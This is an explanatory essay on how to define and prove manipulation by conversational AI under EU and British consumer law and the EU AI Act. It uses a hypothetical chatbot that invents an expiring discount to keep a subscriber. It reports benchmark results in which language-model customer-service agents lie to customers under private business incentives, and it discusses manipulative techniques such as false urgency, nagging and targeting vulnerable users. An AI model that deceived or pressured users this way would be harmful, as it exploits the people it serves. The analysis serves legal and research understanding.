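# Defining manipulation by conversational AI without proving what the user would otherwise have done

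## Manipulation, persuasion and the question of proof

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that answer people in ordinary language, today almost always using a large language model. Companies use them to sell, advise and handle complaints, so the company behind a chatbot often prefers one outcome of the conversation to another. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Much consumer law, and later the EU's AI Act, uses a test of whether a practice led someone, or was likely to lead someone, to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to show for a chatbot because it generates a new conversation for every user. The alternative is to identify manipulation by how the influence works: the techniques in the conversation, their effect on the user's reasoning, and the goal the developers built the system to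 pursue.

### The renewal case

A user asks a subscription service's chatbot to cancel their subscription. The chatbot replies that customers who stay can have a discount that ends tonight, but it has made the discount up. The user stays, later finds out and complains, and the company answers that the user would have stayed anyway.

This example, the renewal case, raises three separate questions: what the chatbot did, whether that changed the user's decision, and whether the user was harmed. A transcript and the company's price list are enough to answer the first. The company's reply addresses only the second, and the company could give it while admitting the lie. A user who stayed because of the lie may enjoy the service every evening or pay for a year without ever using it. Harm therefore matters to what the company owes the user, but it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot manipulated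 them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since most people also object to manipulation meant for the target's own good.

The case is invented, but experiments have produced similar ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test in which language models play customer-service agents in eight lines of business, including subscription cancellation. Each model first answers a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. It then receives a private business reason to withhold that, with no mention of lying, and talks to the customer. Of the eighteen models tested, GPT-5.5 made no false claims under this incentive and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none,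 while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in slightly more than half of the conversations. Without an incentive, false claims were rare. About 95% of the lies about subscriptions involved an invented company policy, though this figure includes runs in which the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive.

Another language model played the customers in these tests, and the researchers set it to be trusting, neutral or suspicious. Among the eleven models that lied often enough to compare, the rate of lying under incentive stayed near 38% for all three types of customer, but the share of lies that worked rose from about 18% with suspicious customers to about 58% with trusting ones. Because the researchers wrote that trustfulness into the simulation, the figures don't estimate how people behave, but they illustrate how a chatbot's conduct and its result can vary separately. A lie that "worked" may not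 have changed a decision. In most of the eight domains, a lie counted as working if the customer missed it and did not get what they were owed, and nobody reran the same conversation without the lie to see how it would have ended.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and calls it pervasive and still not well understood. The other three are easier to define, and small changes to the renewal case produce an example of each.

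Rational persuasion means giving a person facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. The chatbot would be persuading rationally if it truthfully told the user that they are on an old price and would pay more to rejoin later.

Manipulation works by weakening or bypassing that scrutiny. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. A midnight deadline does this by leaving little time to think or compare prices.

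Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, as do several philosophers, and the renewal case is plainly both. But a chatbot could also wear a user down without making a false statement, by answering eight or nine requests to cancel with a plea to reconsider each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging and guilt trips, neither of which requires a lie, among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative.

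Coercion changes a person's options. A chatbot would coerce a user if it threatened a penalty so heavy that no reasonable person could be expected to refuse its demand. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation leaves the options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Nudging changes how a choice appears while leaving every option open and easy to take, for instance by listing "keep my plan" above "cancel". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, meant subtle influences that help people choose better. Whether nudges manipulate is disputed. A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation can quote a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. Defenders say that the surgeon has to quote the odds in some form. The encyclopedia answers that the inevitability of some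 influence does not excuse using it deliberately, and gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door.

Researchers do not all draw the lines in the same places. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) the two overlap: persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or plays on emotional and cognitive weaknesses. The difference matters when reading experiments. A chatbot that changes many minds may have done so with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues concede as much when they define their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour: they term it "persuasive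 efficacy" because the changes may follow from persuasive as well as manipulative moves, though elsewhere in the study they call the same measure "manipulative efficacy". So proof that the user's decision changed would not, taken alone, show manipulation. (What does make an exchange manipulative is a harder matter, on which philosophers have several rival accounts.)

### What would have happened otherwise

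The company's defence in the renewal case is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened had the influence been absent or different, which could mean many things. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took two aspirins and lost her headache. Instead, she might have taken nothing, three aspirins or paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Asking whether the aspirin cured her has no precise meaning until someone specifies which of these alternatives is the comparison.

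The baseline is the alternative against which the chatbot's behaviour is compared. In the renewal case, it could be a chatbot that cancels the subscription at once, a chatbot that honestly asks whether the user has seen the cheaper plan, or a page with a cancel button and no chatbot. Suppose a user would have cancelled if given the button but would have stayed after any friendly conversation. The false discount changed that user's decision compared with the button, but not compared with the honest chatbot. When the company says the user "would have stayed anyway", it is assuming a baseline without stating which one.

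Experiments also have to choose a baseline. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who read information on flip cards, which also favoured one option. Their results therefore measure how the chatbot's effect differed from that of one-sided written information. In the health part of the study, the cards were unusually effective, and participants who talked to a chatbot with a goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their initial view than those who read the cards. The chatbot's effect might have looked quite different if the cards had been neutral.

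Even with a baseline fixed, nobody can observe what one user would otherwise have done, because that user either saw the false discount or did not. An experiment can estimate an average effect by assigning many users at random to one treatment or the other and comparing how many stay. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish the experimenter's question of what tends to follow from a treatment ("effects of causes") from the question, usually a court's, of why something happened to one person ("causes of effects"). They illustrate the distinction with a suit against Pfizer by more than three thousand women who claimed that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found for Pfizer. It held that the women had not shown that the three lower doses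 can cause diabetes, left the question open for the highest dose, and held that the evidence in the two test cases could not show that Lipitor had caused the plaintiffs' diabetes.

Figures that Dawid and colleagues use for a trial of aspirin can also show how much a court can learn from a good experiment on chatbots. Suppose that of 100 users who ask to cancel and meet an honest chatbot, 12 stay, and of 100 similar users who hear about the false discount, 30 stay. The average effect is 18 percentage points. The next question is how probable it is that the lie made the difference for any one of those 30 users.

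The probability that the lie caused a particular user to stay depends on how the 12 who stayed with the honest chatbot would have responded to the lie. If everyone who would stay with an honest chatbot would also stay after the lie, then 12 of the 30 would have stayed anyway and the other 18 stayed because of the lie, which gives a probability of 18 in 30, or 60%. But some people might stay with an honest chatbot and leave if they suspected a sales trick. If all 12 are like that, none of the 30 would have stayed without the lie, and the probability is 100%. The trial results are consistent with both figures and with anything in between. A civil court that asks only whether causation is more likely than not could find for the user, since even the lowest figure is above half. If 20 users had stayed with the honest chatbot instead of 12, the range would be 33% to 100%, and the trial would not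 settle the question for that court. In general, a trial of this kind settles the question for an individual only if the lie more than doubles the number who stay.

This assumes that the complaining user resembles the people in the trial, and that they all received the same treatment. The second assumption fits an adaptive chatbot poorly, because the chatbot may mention a deadline to one user, a sick colleague to another and neither to a third. A trial therefore compares two versions of the chatbot across many conversations, rather than two versions of the conversation that this user had.

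The range can narrow with more data, sometimes to a single point. Suppose that in ordinary use the chatbot itself picks which users hear about the false discount, and that in the company's logs, users who never heard about it and stayed make up 12% of all those who asked to cancel. In the trial, the share of users who would stay without the lie was also 12%. Everyone who would stay without the lie is therefore among those who never heard it, so every user who heard the lie and stayed did so because of it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived this result, and Dawid and colleagues give the medical version. Individual causation can therefore sometimes be proved, but the proof needs both a trial and the logs, and in the renewal case the company controls access to both.

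### Evidence of process and evidence of outcome

Two kinds of evidence bear on the renewal case. Outcome evidence concerns whether beliefs or decisions differed from what they would have been under the baseline. Process evidence concerns how the chatbot influenced the user. It includes the transcript, the techniques in it, the company's instructions to the model and the objective that developers trained it on. In one KnownLieBench scenario, for example, the agent is privately instructed to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". The instruction never mentions lying, but a court that read it would still learn something about why the agent lied.

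Which kind of proof a definition requires matters a great deal in practice, especially to a developer testing a model before release. The model has no real users yet, and it would be unethical to do volunteers serious harm to see whether the model can. Akbulut and colleagues favour measuring process at this stage because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour in advance, and because manipulative behaviour might turn out to predict changed decisions. Their results support the first reason much better than the second. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a goal to pursue. Yet participants' beliefs and actions often did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A developer who counts techniques therefore learns how the model behaves,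 but rather little about how many people it would sway.

Transcripts also sometimes need interpretation. KnownLieBench used a language model to label the conversations, but the model's label for pressure and urgency, such as talk of deadlines, disagreed with human readers in about a third of cases and was dropped from the scoring of tactics. The renewal case is easier than most because records can show whether the discount existed, even though it is a matter of judgement whether the chatbot's talk of "tonight" amounts to undue pressure.

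A regulator deals with thousands of conversations at once, so an average effect is close to what it needs. It can also ask a company for logs or a trial. But averages can hide effects on particular users. If a tactic keeps some users and drives away as many others, the average effect is zero even though the tactic changed many decisions. A chatbot that uses the tactic only on the users most likely to fall for it may barely change the average for all customers. A regulator relying on outcomes alone would have to know in advance which group to look at.

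The court has one user and one finished conversation. It has the best process evidence of the three, since the transcript records the exchange in dispute. Its outcome evidence is the worst, since it cannot observe what the user would have decided otherwise. European consumer law reduces this difficulty by using a test based on how a hypothetical average consumer would be likely to react. The court therefore does not have to reconstruct this user's thinking, but it must still decide what such a consumer would have done without the false discount.

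## The transactional-decision test in European and British consumer law

The Court of Justice of the EU developed the idea of the average consumer in its case law, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 then adopted it as a benchmark. The Directive covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Each member state wrote it into national law, and national courts refer doubtful points to the Court of Justice. The Directive applies to commercial practices of every kind, including a company's use of a chatbot to talk customers out of cancelling, although it was not written with chatbots in mind.

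### The Directive's test step by step

A transactional decision is a consumer's decision whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. The Court of Justice of the EU sets out this definition in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), and it includes decisions to do nothing. Deciding to cancel a subscription or to leave it running is therefore a transactional decision.

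To materially distort someone's economic behaviour is to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and thereby cause a different transactional decision. Both parts are required. An honest price comparison that changes what a person buys is not material distortion, because it doesn't impair their ability to make an informed decision. A confusing comparison also fails the test if the person still buys what they had always meant to buy.

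The general clause, Article 5(2), combines this idea with a standard of conduct. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect of a trader) and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's behaviour. Articles 6 to 8 deal with misleading and aggressive practices, which the drafters considered by far the most common types of unfair practice.

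| Route | What the trader does | What a cancellation chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| General clause (Article 5) | Falls short of professional diligence and impairs informed choice | Sends the user round a loop of menus |
| Misleading action (Article 6) | Gives false information, or deceives by the way it presents true facts | Invents a discount that ends tonight |
| Misleading omission (Article 7) | Hides or leaves out information the consumer needs | Conceals a fee that starts next month |
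| Aggressive practice (Article 8) | Significantly impairs free choice by harassment, coercion or undue influence | Answers each of nine requests to cancel with another plea |

Undue influence means using a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts judging whether a practice is aggressive consider, among other things, its timing and persistence, whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune, and whether the trader made it disproportionately hard to end a contract.

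Under all four routes, the last step is to show that the practice causes the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to. The Directive therefore already requires process evidence, about what the trader did, and then also tests the outcome.

An authority can act without finding a single customer whose decision changed, because "likely to cause" is enough and the consumer is notional. Article 11 lets courts and authorities stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a misleading brochure could be unfair even though the travel agency behind it had taken proper care. Hotels had promised the agency exclusive bookings and then broken the promise. In Dawid and Musio's terms, the Directive replaces a question about the causes of one person's decision with a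 question about the effects a practice tends to have.

Since 2022, EU member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. A user who claims compensation must still connect a loss to the practice, which again raises the question of what that user would otherwise have done.

### A missing laptop in Trento

In March 2008 an Italian supermarket group distributed a leaflet advertising reductions of up to 50% on products including a laptop. One shopper went to the supermarket in Trento during the promotion and found that the laptop was unavailable. He complained to the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, which fined the two companies responsible.

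The companies appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether an effect on the consumer's decision was an extra requirement under Article 6. In the English text, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive, "and in either case" leads the consumer to a different decision. The Italian text has *e in ogni caso*, which can suggest that a likely effect on the decision would be sufficient by itself. The Court replied that the effect was an extra requirement. No language version overrides the others, so the judges looked to the structure of the Directive. Misleading practices are one kind of unfair practice, and every practice that is unfair under the general clause distorts behaviour. A false statement that would change nobody's decision is therefore not a misleading practice under Article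 6.

The same judgment made the requirement much easier to meet, because the judges held that a transactional decision includes any decision directly related to buying, such as entering the shop. To find against the supermarket, a court can ask whether the average consumer would have made the trip without the offer of a cheap laptop, which is far simpler to judge than whether that consumer would have bought something different.

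This matters for chatbots because a conversation contains many small decisions. A user who asks to cancel may decide to hear an offer, to give a phone number for a call back, or to wait until next week. If a false statement probably changed one of these decisions, and the decision was closely enough related to keeping or ending the contract, it helps the company little to argue that the user would have kept the subscription anyway. *Trento Sviluppo* concerned steps towards a purchase, so applying it to steps towards a cancellation is an extension, but a modest one, since the Directive's definition of a transactional decision covers keeping a product as well as buying it.

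### Biases and proof in Compass Banca

The leaflet in Trento concerned a plain question of fact. The test is harder to apply to influence that relies on how true information is presented. The Court of Justice considered such influence in November 2024.

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers an optional insurance policy when they signed for a personal loan. The policy covered risks unrelated to the loan. According to *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025), the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, argued that the framing led customers to see the loan and insurance as one inseparable offer. It wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered that disproportionate and proposed other commitments, which the authority judged insufficient. In November 2019 the AGCM classed the practice as aggressive and fined the bank 4.7 million euros, noting that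 people who apply for loans typically need money quickly.

When the case reached the Council of State, the Italian judges asked whether the average consumer was still the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory or whether the law should take account of psychological research on biased choices. The Court of Justice did not accept that the average consumer had ever been perfectly rational. The average consumer is only reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and cognitive biases can impair their decisions. The reaction of a very credulous or naive consumer does not set the standard.

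But the Court held that the presence of a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affected the average consumer enough to distort their behaviour materially. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a case-law site's summary of the judgment, adds that offering a loan and insurance together is not always aggressive, and that doing so without a cooling-off period is not in itself pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. An authority may impose a cooling-off period only after establishing that the practice is unfair, and only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with the business.

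Hinrichs and De Hert call this a very cautious adaptation of the benchmark and consider the threshold rather high. For a chatbot, this means a regulator could not win merely by identifying a technique in a transcript and citing laboratory studies in which it sways people. The regulator would also need some reason to think that the technique swayed the average consumer in this setting. The judgment leaves open what that reason has to be. A company's own comparison of two versions of its chatbot would be unusually strong evidence, but a regulator would struggle to produce anything similar from outside the company.

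### The British version

Britain adopted the Directive's test in regulations made in 2008, and the High Court examined its causal wording in *Office of Fair Trading v Purely Creative* (2011). The defendants had sent letters and scratchcards telling recipients that they had won a prize. To find out which prize, recipients had to ring a premium-rate number, send text messages or write in, and most had won the least valuable item. Mr Justice Briggs read the test as a "but for" test, under which the court decides whether the average consumer would have made a different transactional decision without the misleading statement or omission.

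That reading partly defines a baseline, which is the same dealings without the misleading element. The Court of Justice has used similar words, comparing the consumer's decision with the one they would have taken in the absence of the practice. This is easy to imagine for a printed letter. With a chatbot, removing one sentence changes the user's next message and everything after it, so the court has to imagine a different conversation.

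Briggs also took the regulations to protect people who take reasonable care of themselves, not the careless or over-hasty. This makes false urgency a difficult case, because a midnight deadline is meant to make people hasty. The sensible test is probably how a careful person would behave when a company that ought to know says an offer is about to disappear, since even careful people sometimes hurry when they believe they have to.

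The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the 2008 regulations in April 2025. It keeps the test for misleading actions, aggressive practices and failures of professional diligence, now phrased only in terms of what is *likely* to cause the average consumer to decide differently. It drops the test for some practices, including those on a blacklist. The Act also broadens the description of vulnerable consumers to include people made vulnerable by their circumstances. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now find that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. Under the CMA's guidance, transactional decisions include steps well short of a purchase.

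The CMA's cases show that ordinary online selling can closely resemble the renewal case. One of the first investigations it opened under the new Act, in November 2025, was into whether the furniture retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when the company had said they would. In 2024 the voucher site Wowcher promised, without a trial, to change its countdown timers after the CMA objected that they put misleading pressure on shoppers. It also agreed to credit more than £4 million to customers who had been signed up to a paid membership. Settlements like this are quick and get customers their money, but no court decides how the average shopper would have behaved without the timer.

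Since 2014, British law has let a consumer who signed a contract or paid after a misleading or aggressive practice undo the deal or claim a discount if the practice was "a significant factor" in the decision. This test concerns the actual consumer, which makes it harder to apply than one about a notional consumer. But a practice can be a significant factor without having tipped the decision, so the consumer can get a remedy without strict proof that they would otherwise have decided differently. A user who had three reasons to stay, one of them the false discount, might satisfy the test even if the other two would have been enough.

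### Staying in the conversation as a decision

Many chatbots sell nothing during a conversation. The maker of a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner, earns money from subscriptions, advertising or data, and benefits if people keep talking. Suppose a user types that they are going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely, and the user stays for another twenty minutes. Staying is not obviously a transactional decision under the existing definition.

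The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would settle whether continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Article 3(3) makes clear that it is. They say this consolidates readings that have emerged over the years, so a regulator could already try the argument under the present Directive. The proposal would replace the Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force.

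For companion chatbots, Article 3(3) would extend the law to decisions as small as staying for another message, and it would be easy to show that a chatbot's reply changed such a decision. A company could assign different replies to users who say goodnight and measure how long each group stays. But almost anything engaging prolongs a conversation, including a good joke or an interesting answer, so this effect can hardly be what separates fair replies from unfair ones. That distinction has to come from the other half of the test, which is whether the reply misled the user, put undue pressure on them or impaired their ability to make an informed decision. In these cases the transactional-decision test comes close to a test of how the influence works.

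The transactional-decision test looks at decisions one by one, so it can miss a dependency that may not show up in any single decision. Someone may freely decide each evening to keep talking to a chatbot and after a year find it hard to stop. The EU has a separate proposal on this for children, the KIDS Act of September 2026. It would require providers of companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would extend to general conversational chatbots (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh asks how a provider is supposed to test for a harm that may only emerge over time, a question the transactional-decision test does not answer.

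### Objections to the benchmark

Lawyers criticised the average-consumer standard long before chatbots existed, and many of their criticisms apply more strongly to a system that adapts to each user.

The most basic complaint is that the benchmark fits personalised influence badly. A television advertisement shows every viewer the same message, so it makes sense to ask how a typical viewer would take it. A chatbot can make a sad plea only to a user who has just mentioned a divorce. The typical user never receives that plea and might ignore it if they did. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars think online systems can infer, amplify or even create vulnerabilities, and that the Directive is ill-equipped to respond. These scholars would treat vulnerability as a condition anyone can be in, rather than a status belonging to particular groups.

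Defenders of the benchmark can point out that it varies with the consumers affected. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group. Article 5(3) also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, where the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. The Digital Fairness Act would add people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair" their judgment. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces this wording to the Directive's existing factors for aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the addition as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable.

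The reply works for the divorced user if a court accepts that a divorce is grave enough. It works less well for someone who is merely tired, or whose weakness for flattery the chatbot discovered during the conversation. A court could define the group more and more narrowly, first as recently divorced users, then as recently divorced users who write late at night. Each narrowing makes the benchmark more realistic, but it also brings the notional consumer closer to the actual one. Eventually the court has to reconstruct one person's decision, which the benchmark was meant to avoid.

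Another objection is that the test relies on judges' intuitions about consumers, which may be wrong and may differ from one judge to another. Under the Directive, the test is not statistical, and judges must use their own judgment to decide how the average consumer would typically react. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to diverge over when a bias has been "duly established", because they have little guidance. They also endorse an older criticism that the Court of Justice intervenes only when it sees considerable consumer confusion.

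Letting judges guess how the average consumer would react has some advantages. It is fast, it spares small consumer groups the cost of an experiment, and a shared fictional consumer gives companies some idea in advance of how courts will judge them. Judges who are unsure can order a survey or an expert report, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg packaging. These arguments are strongest where judges have everyday experience to draw on, as they do with supermarket leaflets. Fewer judges can have much sense of how a reasonably careful person responds to forty minutes of sympathetic conversation with a machine, so the case for a survey or an experiment is much better there.

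The American legal scholar Lauren Willis raised a problem of evidence in *Deception by Design* (2020). Courts have traditionally examined an advertisement and asked what it would convey to ordinary people. When software continually adjusts what each person sees, there may be no single message to examine, and nobody may be able to recreate what a given consumer saw when choosing. Willis concluded that the law should place more responsibility on companies to design their marketing to be fair from the start.

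Chatbots are in one respect an easier case than the web pages Willis had in mind, because the conversation is a written record, if someone keeps it. European law also does not require that a message went out to many people, so a single chatbot conversation can count as a misleading practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told one subscriber the wrong end date for his billing period. He timed his cancellation by that date and had to pay for several days of a service he no longer wanted. The Court of Justice held that wrong information given to a single consumer could be a misleading practice, even if the company had made an honest mistake and the customer could have looked up the date.

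A transcript doesn't show how the conversation would have gone without the alleged manipulation. Rerunning the chatbot with the same opening message may produce a different reply each time, and by the time of a trial the company may have changed its model or instructions. The difficulty Willis describes therefore remains for the outcome half of the test, although the process half is now easier to prove than it was with web pages.

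Finally, the people who have to prove the effect usually don't have the data. A customer knows about one conversation, while the company knows how many customers stayed before and after it introduced a tactic. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2024 Fitness Check of consumer law identified false urgency claims as one of the main problems online. In the public consultation for that review, the Commission had raised the possibility of shifting the burden of proof to traders where only the company understands how its service works.

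Article 12 of the Directive partly eases the burden of proof. A court or authority can require a trader to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate, and can treat the claims as false if the trader fails to do so. Authorities can also demand documents and data in an investigation. But Article 12 concerns only the truth of what the trader said, so a company may have to show that a discount existed but not that its customers would have stayed without one. After *Compass Banca*, an authority relying on a bias has to establish for itself what customers would otherwise have done.

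Industry groups dispute that the case for new rules has been made. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) points out that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such reviews, did not find the evidence base robust enough. This is a fair criticism of the review, but it has less force as an argument about who should bear the burden of proof in a lawsuit, since outsiders' evidence is weak partly because the companies hold the better data.

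### Applying the test to the renewal case

Keeping a subscription is a transactional decision, so the renewal case meets the first element of the test. The price list shows there was no discount, and false information about a price advantage falls within Article 6. If the company claims the discount was real, it can be required to prove that. The company cannot defend itself by showing that no employee intended the chatbot to give false information or that only this user received it.

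That leaves the company's defence that the user would have stayed anyway. As a reply to a claim that the practice was unfair, this is beside the point, because the test concerns the average consumer. The company would have to argue that a reasonably careful customer, already trying to cancel, would probably have decided the same way without the false offer. This is a difficult argument to make about a discount. Price is an ordinary reason for keeping or leaving a subscription, and the company presumably set up its chatbot to make such offers because it expected them to work. Many courts would find the practice misleading on the transcript and the price list alone. (The Directive's blacklist also bans some false deadlines outright, with no need to consider their effect.)

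It is less clear what courts should do with good outcome data. In the earlier illustration, the false discount raised the number of users who stayed from 12 in 100 to 30. It therefore changed at least 18 decisions in every 100, and at most 42 (if it won over all 30 who stayed and drove away the 12 who would otherwise have stayed). Even at 42, most users did what they would have done anyway. A judge who equated the average consumer with the majority would have to conclude that the lie did not change the average consumer's decision, although it more than doubled the number who stayed. The Directive states that the test is not statistical, which allows a judge to avoid this conclusion, but it does not specify what share of changed decisions would be enough.

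The case is harder if the chatbot tells no lies but answers every request to cancel with another plea to stay. The user's lawyer would then have to rely on the rules about aggressive practices. The chatbot's persistence and the obstacle to ending the contract would both count in the user's favour, but a court would still have to find that the pleading significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom of choice. The company could reply that a circumspect adult can ignore a chatbot. The Directive sets no limit on the number of pleas, but the company would probably be right after three and might not be after nine.

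Or suppose the discount is real and does end tonight, but the chatbot mentions it only to users whose messages suggest they are anxious about money. Every statement is true and each user saves money. A regulator would have to show, to the standard of *Compass Banca*, that the timing and targeting distorted the choices of the average member of that group in those circumstances. Any single transcript would look like ordinary good service. Only the company's instructions to the chatbot, or a comparison of many conversations, would show that it was selecting these users.

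## The same test in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by risk and bans a short list of practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation and shares much of its wording with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. This ban is not limited to dealings between businesses and consumers, so it can cover a chatbot that talks someone into a dangerous diet as well as one that sells subscriptions.

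### The elements of the ban

The EU AI Act's *Article 5* prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting people's behaviour materially.
- They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
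- People thereby take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to them or to others, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The Act does not define the techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe subliminal techniques as ones that people cannot consciously notice, such as an image flashed too briefly to register. These have little to do with typed conversation, so the important techniques for chatbots are deceptive ones, which present false or misleading information, and manipulative ones, which typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The false discount in the renewal case is a deceptive technique.

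Article 5(1)(a) takes its conditions about distortion, informed decisions and what people would otherwise have done almost word for word from consumer law, but it adds a harm condition, which the renewal case probably doesn't meet. The European Commission counts financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm, and treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effects on each individual to be "material and significant". A company that tricked a hundred thousand customers out of ten euros each would probably break consumer law without breaking Article 5(1)(a).

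The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these bans without intending its system for that use if the system's design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A regulator can check this by testing the system, and nobody has to show that the material changed anyone's decision. Manipulation is harder to treat this way because a test can show what a chatbot wrote without showing whether it was manipulative. Still, the new bans show that the EU is willing to prohibit an AI system for what it foreseeably produces.

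### Acting before a decision has changed

Suppose a regulator obtains documents showing that a company designed a companion chatbot to push lonely users into expensive loans. The product launches next week, so nobody has borrowed anything yet. Whether Article 5(1)(a) already applies depends on how the word "objective" relates to the later words about "thereby causing them to take a decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

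One reading treats the later words as part of the objective, so it is enough that the company aims to impair users' judgement so that they borrow when they otherwise would not. If a changed decision were always necessary, every case would be a case of "effect" and the word "objective" would add nothing. The ban also applies to placing a system on the market, which happens before most users have used it. And since the harm need only be reasonably likely, it would be odd to make a regulator wait for the decision that leads to it.

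Under the stricter reading, "thereby causing" describes a result that must occur in every case. The text gives this reading some support. The Act covers a practice that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" harm, but unlike the Directive, it does not say that a likely effect on the person's decision is enough. The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, also refers to an objective or effect but omits "thereby causing". A court could infer that the phrase adds a requirement in Article 5(1)(a).

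The guidelines mostly support early action. The European Commission treats objective and effect as separate scenarios, and accepts that even effects need not have fully materialised. Its examples are less consistent. It suggests that a system that impersonates someone could have the objective of distorting behaviour "if the person is effectively deceived", which sounds like a result. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

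The reading that allows early action is the better one, mainly because a ban on marketing a dangerous product should not have to wait until the product has harmed someone. But it still involves a counterfactual, because the regulator must predict whether the product will lead people to do things they would not otherwise do. With the loan chatbot, the design documents would be strong evidence of this, since a company has little reason to pay for pressure on users who it thinks would borrow anyway. The regulator would also have to show that the extra borrowing was likely to do serious harm, which the documents might not cover.

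### How the Commission reads the test

The European Commission calls the Directive "a valid source of inspiration" on material distortion. The Commission borrows the rule that an authority need only show a likely effect on decisions, although this part of Article 5(1)(a) omits the words "likely to". It also borrows the average person as a benchmark, here the average member of the group that the system affects.

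The Commission allows a departure from consumer law that suits chatbots. Where manipulation is so personalised that the average person is a poor guide, an authority may examine whether the system was capable of undermining the autonomy of specific individuals. If a chatbot makes a sad plea only to a user who has mentioned a divorce, the authority would assess what the plea could do to that user, rather than to an imagined average recently divorced user. This still requires a judgement about one person's mind, but it is easier than proving what the user would otherwise have done.

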